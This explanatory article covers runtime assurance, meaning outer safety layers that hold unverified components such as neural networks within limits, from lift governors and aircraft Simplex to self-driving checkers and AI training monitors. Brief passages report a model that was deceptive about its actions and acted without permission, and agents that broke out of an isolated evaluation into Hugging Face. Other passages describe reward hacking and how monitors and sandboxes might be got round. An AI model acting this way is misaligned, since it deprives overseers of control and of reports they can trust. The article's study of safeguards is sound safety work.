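# Nested safety layers that hold AI components to operating limits without knowing their internals

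## The idea, and how it differs from building safety into the model

Runtime assurance is the engineering practice of keeping a component within limits while it operates, when nobody has been able to verify it beforehand. A separate mechanism checks the component's behavior against a stated set of permitted states or actions. When the component reaches the edge of that set, the mechanism blocks it or hands control to something simpler. The mechanism needs no information about the component's internals, so the same arrangement can surround a neural network as easily as a hand-written program. Engineers can also nest these safety layers by putting one mechanism around another.

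The inner component is the complex, unverified part, and the outer layer is the mechanism around it. The operating limits are the permitted states or actions. The fallback is the simpler behaviour that takes over, which engineers have verified separately.

A passenger lift has all of these. Suppose a manufacturer lets a learned program choose the speed of the motor to shorten waiting times. That program is the inner component, and nobody can be certain what speed it will command on a given trip. A loop of rope travels with the car and turns a pulley, the overspeed governor, whose weights swing outwards as it spins faster. At a set speed somewhat above the normal maximum, the weights open a switch that cuts power to the motor, and a spring closes the brake. The set speed is the operating limit, the governor is the outer layer and the brake is the fallback. The governor works the same way whether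 the car went too fast because of a programming error, a faulty sensor or a learned program that found a reckless method of cutting waiting times.

The lift also shows the benefit of nesting safety layers. If the brake has worn out or the hoisting ropes have snapped, the car keeps accelerating. The governor then grips its own rope, which pulls wedges on the car against the guide rails. The wedges work without electricity, the brake or the hoisting ropes. Each layer is simpler than what it encloses and can take control from it, while the learned program cannot close the switch again. A single layer would have to be gentle enough for everyday use and certain to work in the worst case. With two layers, the brake can handle milder events smoothly, and the wedges can be crude because they almost never operate.

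The guarantee depends on three assumptions, and a guarantee stated together with its assumptions is called a contract. First, the governor must act while the car is still in a recoverable state, one from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. The rule for when to switch to the fallback is the central design problem in the aircraft systems that use this approach. Second, the program must have no way of moving the car except through parts that the governor can stop. This no-bypass condition is easy to meet for a car on rails and much harder for software with a network connection. Third, the load must stay under the rated weight and the rails must be sound, or the wedges may not hold.

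Someone also had to decide that excess speed counts as a violation. That decision is the specification. The governor enforces only this specification, so it does nothing about doors that open between floors.

### Why engineers bound what they cannot verify

The obvious alternative, testing the inner component until its record is good enough, takes far too long for the most demanding uses. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) describes the aviation guideline ARP 4754, which allows a safety-critical function such as flight control to fail at most $10^{-9}$ times per working hour, or once in a billion hours.

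Suppose that failures arrive at random at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below $10^{-9}$, testers need a failure-free run so long that a component with exactly that rate would survive it only 5% of the time. Setting $e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05$ gives

$$T = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3.0}{10^{-9}} = 3.0 \times 10^{9}\ \text{hours},$$

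which is some 340,000 years. A thousand units running in parallel would still need about 340 years, and this is the favourable case. One failure during the trial raises the requirement to roughly 4.7 billion hours. A change to the software that could affect its failures starts the count again, and the whole calculation assumes that the trial resembles conditions in service.

Engineers can trace each piece of conventional flight software to a written requirement and check it, but they cannot do this with neural networks. Mathematical proof is possible for small networks, but Levy and Perl note that the problem is NP-complete (no known method stays fast as the network grows) and that proof becomes unworkable beyond a few thousand neurons. Proof also requires the network's weights, which commercial suppliers rarely provide.

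Levy and Perl favour a statistical shortcut that needs no such access. Their tool disturbs an input at random many times and records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong answer each time. It then fits a bell curve to those scores to estimate the probability that a wrong answer will cross a threshold. On networks small enough to check exactly, such as a 300-neuron collision-avoidance system, the estimates came within 1% of the true value. Fitting a curve saves test time, but an estimate of one failure in a billion depends almost entirely on the shape of a tail that nobody has sampled, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bell-curve assumption does not hold in every domain. The method also covers only random disturbances, not deliberate attacks.

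An outer layer reduces the amount of testing the learned component needs. Suppose that component must be shown to reach its operating limit no more than once in a thousand hours, which takes about 3,000 failure-free hours, or four months. If the outer layer and its fallback then fail on no more than one in a million of those occasions, the combined rate is at most $10^{-3} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-9}$ per hour. The strictest requirement now applies to a simple mechanism, such as a pulley and a pair of wedges, or to a short program that engineers can analyse completely. Multiplying the rates is valid only if the outer layer is no more likely to fail when the inner component does. Common-cause failure, in which one shared weakness or event defeats several layers at once, would violate that condition.

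### The case for building safety in

The opposite approach, monolithic safety, relies on one system's own trained or built-in dispositions to make it safe. For a language model, this means training it to refuse harmful requests, ask before doing something drastic and report honestly what it did, with no separate mechanism to stop it if the training fails.

There is a good case for building safety into the model. A lift has one quantity that matters most, and it is easy to measure. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, an essay on technical safeguards, compares AI with aviation, where engineers can track a single outcome such as a safe landing. A general-purpose AI can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can, and no list of limits covers them all. If an assistant has access to someone's files, a limit that forbids deletion prevents ordinary housekeeping, but a limit that allows it also lets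 the assistant erase the only copy of a thesis. An outer layer that receives only a file name and a command has no measure of what the file is worth to its owner, whereas a well-disposed assistant might ask before deleting it.

Dispositions also apply in situations that nobody listed. The essay describes alignment, or acting as people intend, as doing the right thing "even when you are out of the training distribution", meaning in circumstances unlike those in training. Its goal is what it calls reasonable compliance, in which the system follows its specification precisely where the specification is clear and follows its spirit, as an ordinary person would judge it, where there are gaps. A governor can only enforce the clear parts. In the gaps, an outer layer either lets everything through or blocks everything, and both can do damage.

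The case against monolithic safety is mostly empirical. Levy and Perl cite work in which small changes in the formatting of a prompt, with no change in meaning, moved leading language models between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5–20%, far above one in a billion. Dispositions can also get worse from one version to the next. In September 2026 the AI developer OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and that it would press on with a task without asking for permission. Internal tests caught the regression, but the episode is a reason not to rely on dispositions alone.

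*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* calls for defence in depth, meaning several safeguards that back each other up, rather than relying only on safety built into the model. It concedes that nobody yet knows how to make an AI comply with a specification to an arbitrary level of reliability. One of its arguments also favours outer layers. Societies already keep corporations and large software systems in order without fully understanding them, by holding them to specifications, regulations and contracts. On that view, a detailed understanding of a model's internals is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

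### Controls outside the model and inside it

Controls on an AI model also differ in where they act. Extrinsic controls, such as the governor, act on the model's visible behaviour, while intrinsic controls, such as training, act inside the model. This distinction is different from the one between outer layers and monolithic safety. For example, a classifier that reads patterns of numbers inside a running network and raises an alarm depends on the model's internals, but it is not monolithic because it is a separate mechanism. Retraining the model can shift those patterns, so the classifier may need rebuilding, whereas a limit on which files the model can delete would not.

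*All Governances Papers*, a collection of summaries from the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, includes a report on loss of control over AI that applies a similar split to policy. The report finds that methods for assessing a model's capabilities and propensities are too immature to support systematic governance, and proposes acting on factors outside the system while those questions stay open. Engineers justify an outer safety layer in the same way. When they are uncertain about a component's internals, they place the limits where they don't depend on those internals.

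Safety engineers also traditionally prefer removing a hazard to building barriers against it, and prefer barriers to warnings or procedures that depend on good conduct. For a software agent, withholding a password is better than blocking its misuse, which is better than instructing the agent not to misuse it. A trained disposition is hard to rank this way. Like a procedure, it depends on the conduct of the thing that needs controlling, which is a reason to rank it low. But the ranking concerns how dependable a control is within its scope, and a disposition can have a much wider scope than any barrier.

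### Extending the chain to n levels

Participants in online discussions of AI safety have proposed extending the lift's two layers to a chain of any length. The most capable system is at the top, with simpler and more robust ones below it, down to a microcontroller that can only apply the brakes. At each time step, the levels below check the data stream from the system in charge for missed deadlines, corrupt messages or a report of low confidence. Another check tests whether the current input resembles the training data, for example by using an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct that data. If the autoencoder reconstructs a new input badly, the input is probably unfamiliar, and control passes down to the first system with enough confidence to act. People write and formally verify the framework that holds the chain together, and no AI system in the chain can modify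 the framework.

In the proposal's example, a robot trained to work inside a factory gets out through a door. The outdoors looks like nothing in its training data, so control passes to a simpler network whose only function is to stop the robot quickly without letting it fall over. The robot halts a few feet from the exit. The reasoning is that developers have measured the main system's safety only inside a simulator, so that system should control the robot only where the world looks like the simulator.

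Unlike the governor, which measures the effect that matters, a familiarity check measures the input, so it can miss harm that a system does in surroundings it knows well. The plan also relies on reports of low confidence from the system that needs watching. The proposer accepted that it would still need interpretability (methods for working out what a network is computing) and some way to restrict deception, so the design does not work purely from outside the system.

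One critic replied that the plan had no hope of addressing the hardest and most important safety problems of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. The critic added that any need for interpretability was worrying because existing methods were so poor. The proposer asked what the main flaw was, noting that industry already used designs of this kind. The critic declined to elaborate, leaving the verdict with very little argument to support it. The critic's strongest argument would probably be that a highly capable inner component, unlike a lift motor, could search for ways around the layers. The proposal does not address this, though it may still be sound for a factory robot.

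### How developers combine the approaches

In practice, developers use both approaches. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the safeguards that leading developers use against misuse for weapons and cyberattacks. Filtering the training data and adjusting the model's behaviour after the main training act on the model itself, while monitoring and access control act on its deployment. Developers also use evaluations before release to help decide whether and how to deploy the model.

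OpenAI has set out the combination in more detail for training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks and strengthening whatever scored well.) The proposal borrows the idea of a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

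OpenAI's guidelines, described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, combine alignment training, containment and monitoring. Alignment training includes removing flawed tasks from the training data and penalising reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by a route its trainers did not intend. Developers should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested. For containment, OpenAI recommends strengthening the sandboxes, the isolated computing environments in which models run, and having models from the same training run attack them to find gaps. Monitoring should catch misaligned actions as they happen and alert a person on call. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement-learning training, not to deployment.

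*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the organisational measures. Someone outside the team that wrote the safety case must look for flaws in it and write a dissent report, and each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the training run. If nobody responds to a priority alert within a set time, training pauses automatically. This pause is a fallback in the strict sense because it takes effect without anyone having to judge what the model was doing. Mowshowitz was unsure whether the full set of measures would be enough, but thought it would be far ahead of existing practice if OpenAI implemented it fully.

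OpenAI's monitoring combines an intrinsic first stage with later stages that are partly extrinsic. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers inspect the model's internal activations at every token, the small unit of text that a model produces at each step. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's tool use and any available reasoning. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert is false; otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. If the classifiers misread the activations, a case could fail to reach the investigators.

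The balance also shifts over a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) puts more weight on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when the model's alignment is less certain, and more on alignment and system-level controls as the model gains wider access. Earlier that year, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation that was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

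During training, at least, the fallback can simply be to pause the run, which prevents further harm provided that the pause stops everything the model has set in motion. An aircraft cannot pause in flight, so its fallback has to be able to keep flying it.

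## Aircraft: a simple verified system that can overrule a complex one

An unverified controller can fly an aircraft safely if a simpler one can always take over in time. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, is a widely used design for this. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presented it as a way to upgrade a control system while it is running, and demonstrated it on a process that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing. Engineers could try a new controller before anyone had proved it correct, because a trusted one stayed ready to take over.

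### How Simplex works

In Simplex, the inner component is a complex controller, which runs most of the time because it performs better, and the fallback is a simpler controller. A decision module sits between the two and the machine, and repeats the same cycle many times a second:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module predicts the state that the command would lead to.
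3. If the fallback could still recover from that state, the command goes through.
4. If it could not, or if the module cannot tell, the module rejects the command and the fallback takes control.
5. Once the machine is well inside its limits again, control can return to the complex controller.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with two programs that sort lists, a slow one that engineers have verified and a fast one that they have not. The fast program goes first, and a small verified component lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. When it finishes, a quick pass down the list checks that the items are in order. If they are not, or if the fast program runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and the proof would still hold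 if a person replaced the fast program and sorted the list by hand.

Control is harder to check than sorting because there is often no way to tell whether a command, such as two degrees of left rudder, is correct. Simplex instead tests only whether the machine would remain recoverable. A mediocre command can pass this test, so the guarantee covers safety but not the quality of the flying.

Sha lists three properties that engineers need to verify: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the fallback or the switching software, the fallback runs on time, and the fallback works correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed could occur. Verifying these properties doesn't require analyzing the complex controller, so engineers can replace it without repeating the proof.

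Sha uses the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise. Confidence in the secondary controller comes from its simplicity and long service record rather than from a formal proof.

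Adding a second controller does not always make a system more reliable. Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 paper, both titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, summarise the paper's argument that splitting a development budget between different versions of a program can raise or lower reliability, depending on how the versions fit together. Two complex controllers that check each other may both be wrong, so it matters more to have one simple, reliable core that can perform the critical functions alone.

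### The moment to switch

The difficult part of Simplex is working out when a state stops being recoverable. Consider an aircraft descending at $v = 100$ m/s, with a fallback that pulls it out of the dive. The recovery takes $t_d = 1$ s to start, because the aircraft has to roll upright, and then accelerates the aircraft upwards at $a = 40$ m/s². The height it needs is

$$h = v\,t_d + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 100 + \frac{100^2}{2 \times 40} = 100 + 125 = 225\ \text{m}.$$

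The acceleration is realistic for a fighter. In a 5-G pull with the wings level, the wings produce lift of five times the aircraft's weight. Gravity cancels one of the five, leaving an upward acceleration of about 39 m/s². The formula simplifies by treating all the lift as vertical, whereas in a steep dive part of it pushes the aircraft forwards over the ground.

A monitor that checks every 0.1 s needs a further 10 m, because the aircraft could otherwise be just above 225 m at one check and almost 10 m below that height at the next. The switch must therefore happen at 235 m if the descent rate stays constant between checks.

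A complex controller might not keep the descent rate constant. If it accelerated the aircraft downwards at 40 m/s² for the tenth of a second between checks, the descent rate would reach 104 m/s and the whole manoeuvre would need about 250 m. An aircraft that had been just above 235 m at the previous check would hit the ground. The margin has to cover the worst command the inner component could issue between checks, because the design assumes nothing about that component's behaviour.

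A single fixed height would not work well either. At 200 m/s the aircraft needs 200 m before the pull starts, 500 m during it and 20 m for the monitor, a total of 720 m. A 720 m limit would needlessly restrict slow descents, and a 235 m limit would be fatal in a fast one.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, express this as a difference between two sets of states. The constraint set, $C_A$, contains every state that breaks no rule at present. In the example, that means any height above zero. The safe set, $C_S$, contains only those states from which the system can go on obeying the rule for ever. Leaving out the monitor's margin, the safe set for a descending aircraft is

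$$C_S = \left\{(h, v) : h \ge v\,t_d + \frac{v^2}{2a}\right\}.$$

Their example is a car driving at a wall at 100 miles per hour from two feet away. The car is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but no brakes could keep it in the set.

The safe set depends on the fallback as well as on the laws of motion. If damage halved the upward acceleration to 20 m/s², the recovery would need 350 m, and a switch at 235 m would come far too late. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, addresses this weakness. Simplex handles software faults efficiently, but a physical failure can change how the machine responds, and the original design may then stop working. Hobbs and colleagues warn more generally that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates significantly from it.

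Switching is also abrupt. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative, the active set invariance filter, which changes the command only as much as safety requires. A common version finds the permitted command $u_{\text{act}}$ closest to the inner component's command $u_{\text{des}}$ by minimising $\lVert u_{\text{act}} - u_{\text{des}} \rVert$. A filter on the descending aircraft could limit the descent rate increasingly tightly as it neared the ground, instead of allowing a full dive down to 235 m and then pulling 5 G.

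### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The US Air Force uses the same approach in its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on F-16 fighters in 2014. The inner component is usually a human pilot rather than a learned controller, but the same logic applies because a pilot is complex, can't be verified in advance, and can lose consciousness. Sha gives a similar example from medicine, in which a hospital patient presses a button for more morphine and the pump has to remain safe however often the patient presses it.

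In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 G, according to Hobbs and colleagues. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than 10 seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. At about the third call, as the aircraft passed 9,000 feet, Auto GCAS took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

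The simplified formula's estimate is close to the height the aircraft actually lost. A fall of 9,000 feet in 10 seconds averages about 274 m/s, at which the formula gives a recovery height of about 1,200 m, or 4,000 feet. Shapiro reports in the Air Force feature article *Point of Recovery* that the aircraft descended to under 4,400 feet, so it lost roughly 4,600 feet after the instructor's third call. The aircraft was probably descending faster than the average by then, which would explain some of the difference.

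Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's trajectory from its position and motion, and compares it with an onboard digital terrain map. Shapiro writes that the system first prompts the pilot to act. According to Edwards AFB, the California base where the Air Force tested the system, the automatic recovery starts the moment the predicted trajectory touches the terrain profile. The autopilot then rolls the aircraft upright, pulls about 5 G until the aircraft is clear of the terrain, and returns control to the pilot. For a recovery that starts this late to miss the ground, the prediction has to allow for the recovery manoeuvre itself, as the 225 m does in the example.

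The designers gave the system three requirements in strict order:

1. **Do no harm.** It must not make the aircraft lose controlled flight, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. **Do not interfere.** Pilots must be able to fly low, use weapons, dogfight and fly in close formation without unnecessary interventions.
3. **Prevent collisions.** It must steer the aircraft away from the ground.

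The system's purpose, preventing crashes into the ground, comes last because an F-16 spends nearly all its time in no danger of one. A system that intervened readily would have many more chances to cause trouble than to prevent it.

The technology took a long time to be approved. Shapiro reports that it was fully functional in the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme on the basis of accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, found that the earlier analysis had counted accidents without the flying hours needed to turn them into rates. After adding those hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure.

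Developers then tested the system on 103 flights, with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. If the tests resembled real emergencies, the method used earlier for failure-free hours gives 95% confidence that the chance of failure per recovery is below about one in 560. This is strong evidence for a system that steps in when a pilot would otherwise die. But it falls far short of showing the one-in-a-million chance that the earlier calculation needed, so a claim that strict would have to rest mainly on analysis of the software and its fallback.

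### Counting the saves

Published counts of saves differ, partly because they come from different years. Shapiro gives four by May 2016. An Air Force Research Laboratory article, written when the latest confirmed save was from July 2020, gives 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. The laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists the latest official figure, 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. The pilot counts are higher because some F-16s have two seats.

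The manufacturer's count is one higher. Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology*, also undated, lists 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that a company executive repeated those numbers as a minimum in December 2026, when she announced that Israeli F-16s would receive the system.

Counts also differ because people disagree about what a save is. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) quotes an estimate of 15 people alive because of the system, which would match 12 F-16 pilots and three F-22 pilots. But Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* found that Lockheed Martin accepted only one of the three F-22 cases as a save. In that case, from June 2020, the software pulled a disoriented pilot out of an inverted dive at about 600 miles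 per hour.

In one of the disputed cases, over the Gulf of Mexico in 2016, the pilot heard an alert at 1,540 feet and pulled up without any automatic recovery. The Air Force Safety Center still counted it as a save because the pilot was disoriented and would probably have kept descending without the alert. Counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the system, which is much easier when the pilot was unconscious.

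The F-22's version is also cruder. It uses a minimum altitude set by the pilot rather than a continuous comparison with the terrain below. This limit is easier to analyse than a terrain map, but it cannot follow a valley. Lockheed Martin told Popular Science that it lacked the onboard data for its usual analysis of the F-22 cases.

Even a perfect count of saves leaves out the crashes that the system failed to prevent and the times it took control unnecessarily. The Air Force Research Laboratory states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the F-16 accidents in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, but the number of saves cannot confirm that figure without the number of crashes the system failed to prevent.

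### Black-Box Simplex

Auto GCAS relies on a fixed, well-tested manoeuvre. Many useful fallbacks are harder to verify. For example, a planner that steers one aircraft around several others may work well in practice, but nobody can prove in advance that it will find a way out of every situation. Black-Box Simplex, a variant of the original design, allows such a fallback by checking each plan the fallback produces during operation.

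The complex controller proposes its next command. The fallback then proposes a plan to fly after that command, ending in a state where the aircraft could remain safely, such as level flight above all nearby terrain. The decision module simulates the command followed by the plan. If every predicted state is within the operating limits, it carries out the command and stores the plan. Otherwise, it discards both and carries out the plan stored in the previous cycle, which has already passed the test.

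Suppose the aircraft from the earlier example starts its dive with a valid recovery plan already stored. At 240 m, the complex controller commands another 0.1 s of descent, which would take the aircraft to 230 m. Recovering from there would take 225 m of height and bottom out at 5 m, so the module allows the command and stores the recovery plan. At 230 m, the controller issues the same command. A recovery from 220 m would end 5 m below ground, so the module rejects the command and runs the stored plan, which clears the ground by 5 m.

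If the fallback had malfunctioned at 250 m and produced a nonsensical plan, the check would have failed. The aircraft would then have pulled up early using the plan from the previous cycle, clearing the ground by 25 m. A bad fallback reduces performance but not safety. This follows by induction, because the aircraft starts with a checked plan, and each cycle either replaces it with another checked plan or carries it out.

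The simulation, rather than the fallback, must now be proven reliable. Its model of the aircraft and its surroundings must be accurate enough and account for any uncertainty about wind or other traffic, and the computer must finish the simulation before the next command is due. The first plan must also be valid, because checking plans cannot help an aircraft that starts in a state from which no plan can save it.

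### Simplex around a neural network

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tested a conventional Simplex design on two machines with learned components. They treated neural networks as untrustworthy by definition and did not try to verify them.

The system runs on a single chip, which a small program called a hypervisor divides into two isolated parts. One part runs the neural network under a general-purpose operating system such as Linux. The other handles the sensors, motors, monitor and fallback, typically under an operating system built for precise timing. Since the network has no direct connection to the motors, it cannot bypass the monitor. If the network's output arrives late, the fallback can act instead. This matters because the software and graphics processors that run neural networks are usually fast but sometimes slow.

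The first machine was a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm to keep a pole balanced upright. The pole falls quickly if the controller makes a mistake, so it is a good test of timing. The researchers used Lyapunov analysis, which finds an energy-like quantity that keeps falling as a controller brings the system back to balance. For a simple fallback controller, this gives a region of angles and speeds from which the pole will always return upright in the mathematical model. The monitor switches to the fallback before the pendulum leaves that region.

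The second was a small wheeled rover with a camera and a laser scanner. The researchers could not easily write equations for every dangerous situation a rover might meet, so they used a safety envelope, which can limit speed, position and distance from nearby obstacles. An envelope is much easier to define than the pendulum's region, but it gives weaker assurance, because whether a rover can stop from every state inside it depends on how well someone chose the limits.

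Nesti and colleagues report that the fallback prevented faults caused by the learned component on both machines. Laboratory tests on two machines are little evidence of how often such a system would fail in service, but they show that the same architecture can work with very different monitors.

The design also has drawbacks. Switching back and forth between two controllers can make a machine unstable even if each is stable alone. A common solution is hysteresis, where control returns to the network only after the machine has moved well inside the boundary. Putting the network and its fallback on one chip saves weight and power compared with separate computers, but a chip failure could disable both.

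### When the outer layer causes the accident

The main objection to all these designs is that any system with the authority to prevent an accident can also cause one. Suppose an F-16 is flying safely in close formation beneath another aircraft when a navigation fault makes its recorded altitude 200 m too low. Its collision avoidance system could wrongly predict that it will hit the ground, and pull up at 5 G into the aircraft above. Verifying the fallback would not prevent this, because the fallback would perform its manoeuvre perfectly but the monitor would have triggered it using the wrong altitude, and an outer layer can respond only to what its sensors measure.

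Engineers reduce unnecessary recoveries partly through the order of the F-16 requirements. The system must first do no harm and then not interfere, so it has to intervene as late as it safely can. Waiting reduces the safety margin, by 10 m for each extra tenth of a second in the earlier example, so late intervention is safe only if the engineers' model and measurements are accurate.

Such systems are also tested for unwanted activations. The US Navy and Marine Corps have developed a similar system for older F/A-18 Hornets, which warns the pilot, levels the wings and then pulls up. *VX-31 proves life-saving ATAWS ready for legacy Hornets*, a November 2025 article from DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports that 16 of the 64 test flights checked that the system would not issue false warnings or take control unnecessarily over desert and mountains. Lt. Col. Timothy Burchett, who commanded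 one of the test squadrons, said that taking control away from a pilot requires "extreme diligence". The testers saw only minor anomalies and did not change the design, and the Navy planned to start installing the system in early 2026.

Engineers can also compare several independent sensors and switch off the outer layer when their readings disagree. This is reasonable on a crewed aircraft, since the pilot goes back to flying without the extra protection. If an unverified program is flying the aircraft, however, switching off the outer layer leaves that program in sole control, so the layer would need another fallback that works with poor measurements, such as a gentle climb.

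Adding more layers does not remove the difficulty, because avoiding one hazard can create another. The Air Force Research Laboratory combined ground and mid-air collision avoidance in a single system, Auto ICAS, and demonstrated it in flight tests in 2017. A combined system can account for both a mountain and an aircraft overhead, whereas two separate systems might issue conflicting commands. NASA's architecture with several monitors, described in a later section, raises the same question of which monitor should prevail. An outer layer can also depend on new equipment. When the laboratory described Auto ICAS, the system still lacked a fast, encrypted data link for aircraft to share their positions.

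The F-16 pilot can override Auto GCAS, and squadron checklists include making sure that it is on. The override is a deliberate exception to the no-bypass condition. A conscious pilot who can see that the altitude reading is wrong should be able to stop the recovery, and the system's most valuable rescues involve pilots who are unable to override it. The same exception would be hard to justify for a learned controller. If the controller wrongly classified a dive as safe, that error could lead it both to start the dive and to cancel the recovery.

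## Road vehicles: checking the planner, and what happens when the fallback is wrong

Self-driving cars can use a similar arrangement, in which the inner component is a complex planner that proposes a path, and the outer layer is a simpler system that either accepts the path or orders a safe stop. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, calls the planner the doer and the outer layer the checker.

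Checking a path is much easier than choosing one. A planner has to balance comfort, speed, traffic law and the likely behaviour of everyone nearby, while a checker only has to confirm that the path hits nothing and leaves room to stop. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes one such checker, which calculates where the planner's command could take the car over a short period, and where another vehicle could go if it kept its speed and direction. If the two regions overlap, or if the car's region touches an obstacle, a safety controller takes over. The weak point is the assumption about the other vehicle, since drivers sometimes brake suddenly.

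### Why a stop is not always safe

The fallback is often very simple. Nesti and colleagues note that it typically runs a halt procedure or uses classical control. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) gives the example of a car that falls back on a predefined driving rule, which is guaranteed to be safe "in certain situations".

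A car that stops in a fast lane may cause a pile-up, and one that stops on a level crossing is in more danger than before. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving test vehicle in 2018, counts 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test vehicles in autonomous mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle ran into the back of the test vehicle. The count doesn't show how many of these followed unexpected braking, but it does show that a car's safety depends on the traffic behind it.

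Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2023), in *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving*, distinguish between fail-safe and fail-operational systems. Driver-assistance features can be fail-safe. Because a human is driving, they may do nothing when unsure, and the main requirement is that any reaction is correct. Once the system drives and watches the road, it has to be fail-operational, which means reacting correctly in every situation, including after a fault. At the higher levels of automation, it must also be able to reach a safe state by itself, for example by pulling over.

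To pull over, the car has to know where it is, where the kerb is and what lies between them. A fallback that needs all of this is not much simpler than the planner, and it may depend on the same perception software that has just failed.

### A rule for following distance

A checker also needs a definition of a safe path. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed one called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

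They wanted a rule that engineers could prove because road testing runs into the same problem as testing flight software. They estimated that showing a car causes fewer than one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving. They also rejected simulation as an alternative to road testing. A simulator might predict one planner's accident rate perfectly and still be wrong about the next planner, which could occasionally make an odd move that confuses human drivers and that nobody thought to simulate.

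RSS is meant to guarantee that a car will not cause an accident. It cannot guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can do nothing if one of them swerves into it, and the only way to avoid such positions is to stay parked. RSS turns the legal duty of care into five rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not take right of way that others have not given, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

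For the first rule, the minimum safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction is

$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\,a)^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

where:

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars
- $\rho$ is the rear car's response time
- $a$ is the most that the rear car could accelerate during that time
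- $b_{\min}$ is the least braking that the rear car will then apply
- $b_{\max}$ is the hardest braking expected of the front car
- $[x]_+$ means that a negative result counts as zero.

The formula describes a bad case in which the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still speeding up. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third gives its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance.

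Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph), with $\rho = 0.5$ s, $a = 3$ m/s², $b_{\min} = 4$ m/s² and $b_{\max} = 8$ m/s². Then

$$d_{\min} = 10 + 0.375 + \frac{21.5^2}{8} - \frac{20^2}{16} = 10 + 0.375 + 57.8 - 25 \approx 43\ \text{m}.$$

This is slightly more than the two-second gap that driving instructors teach, which would be 40 m at that speed.

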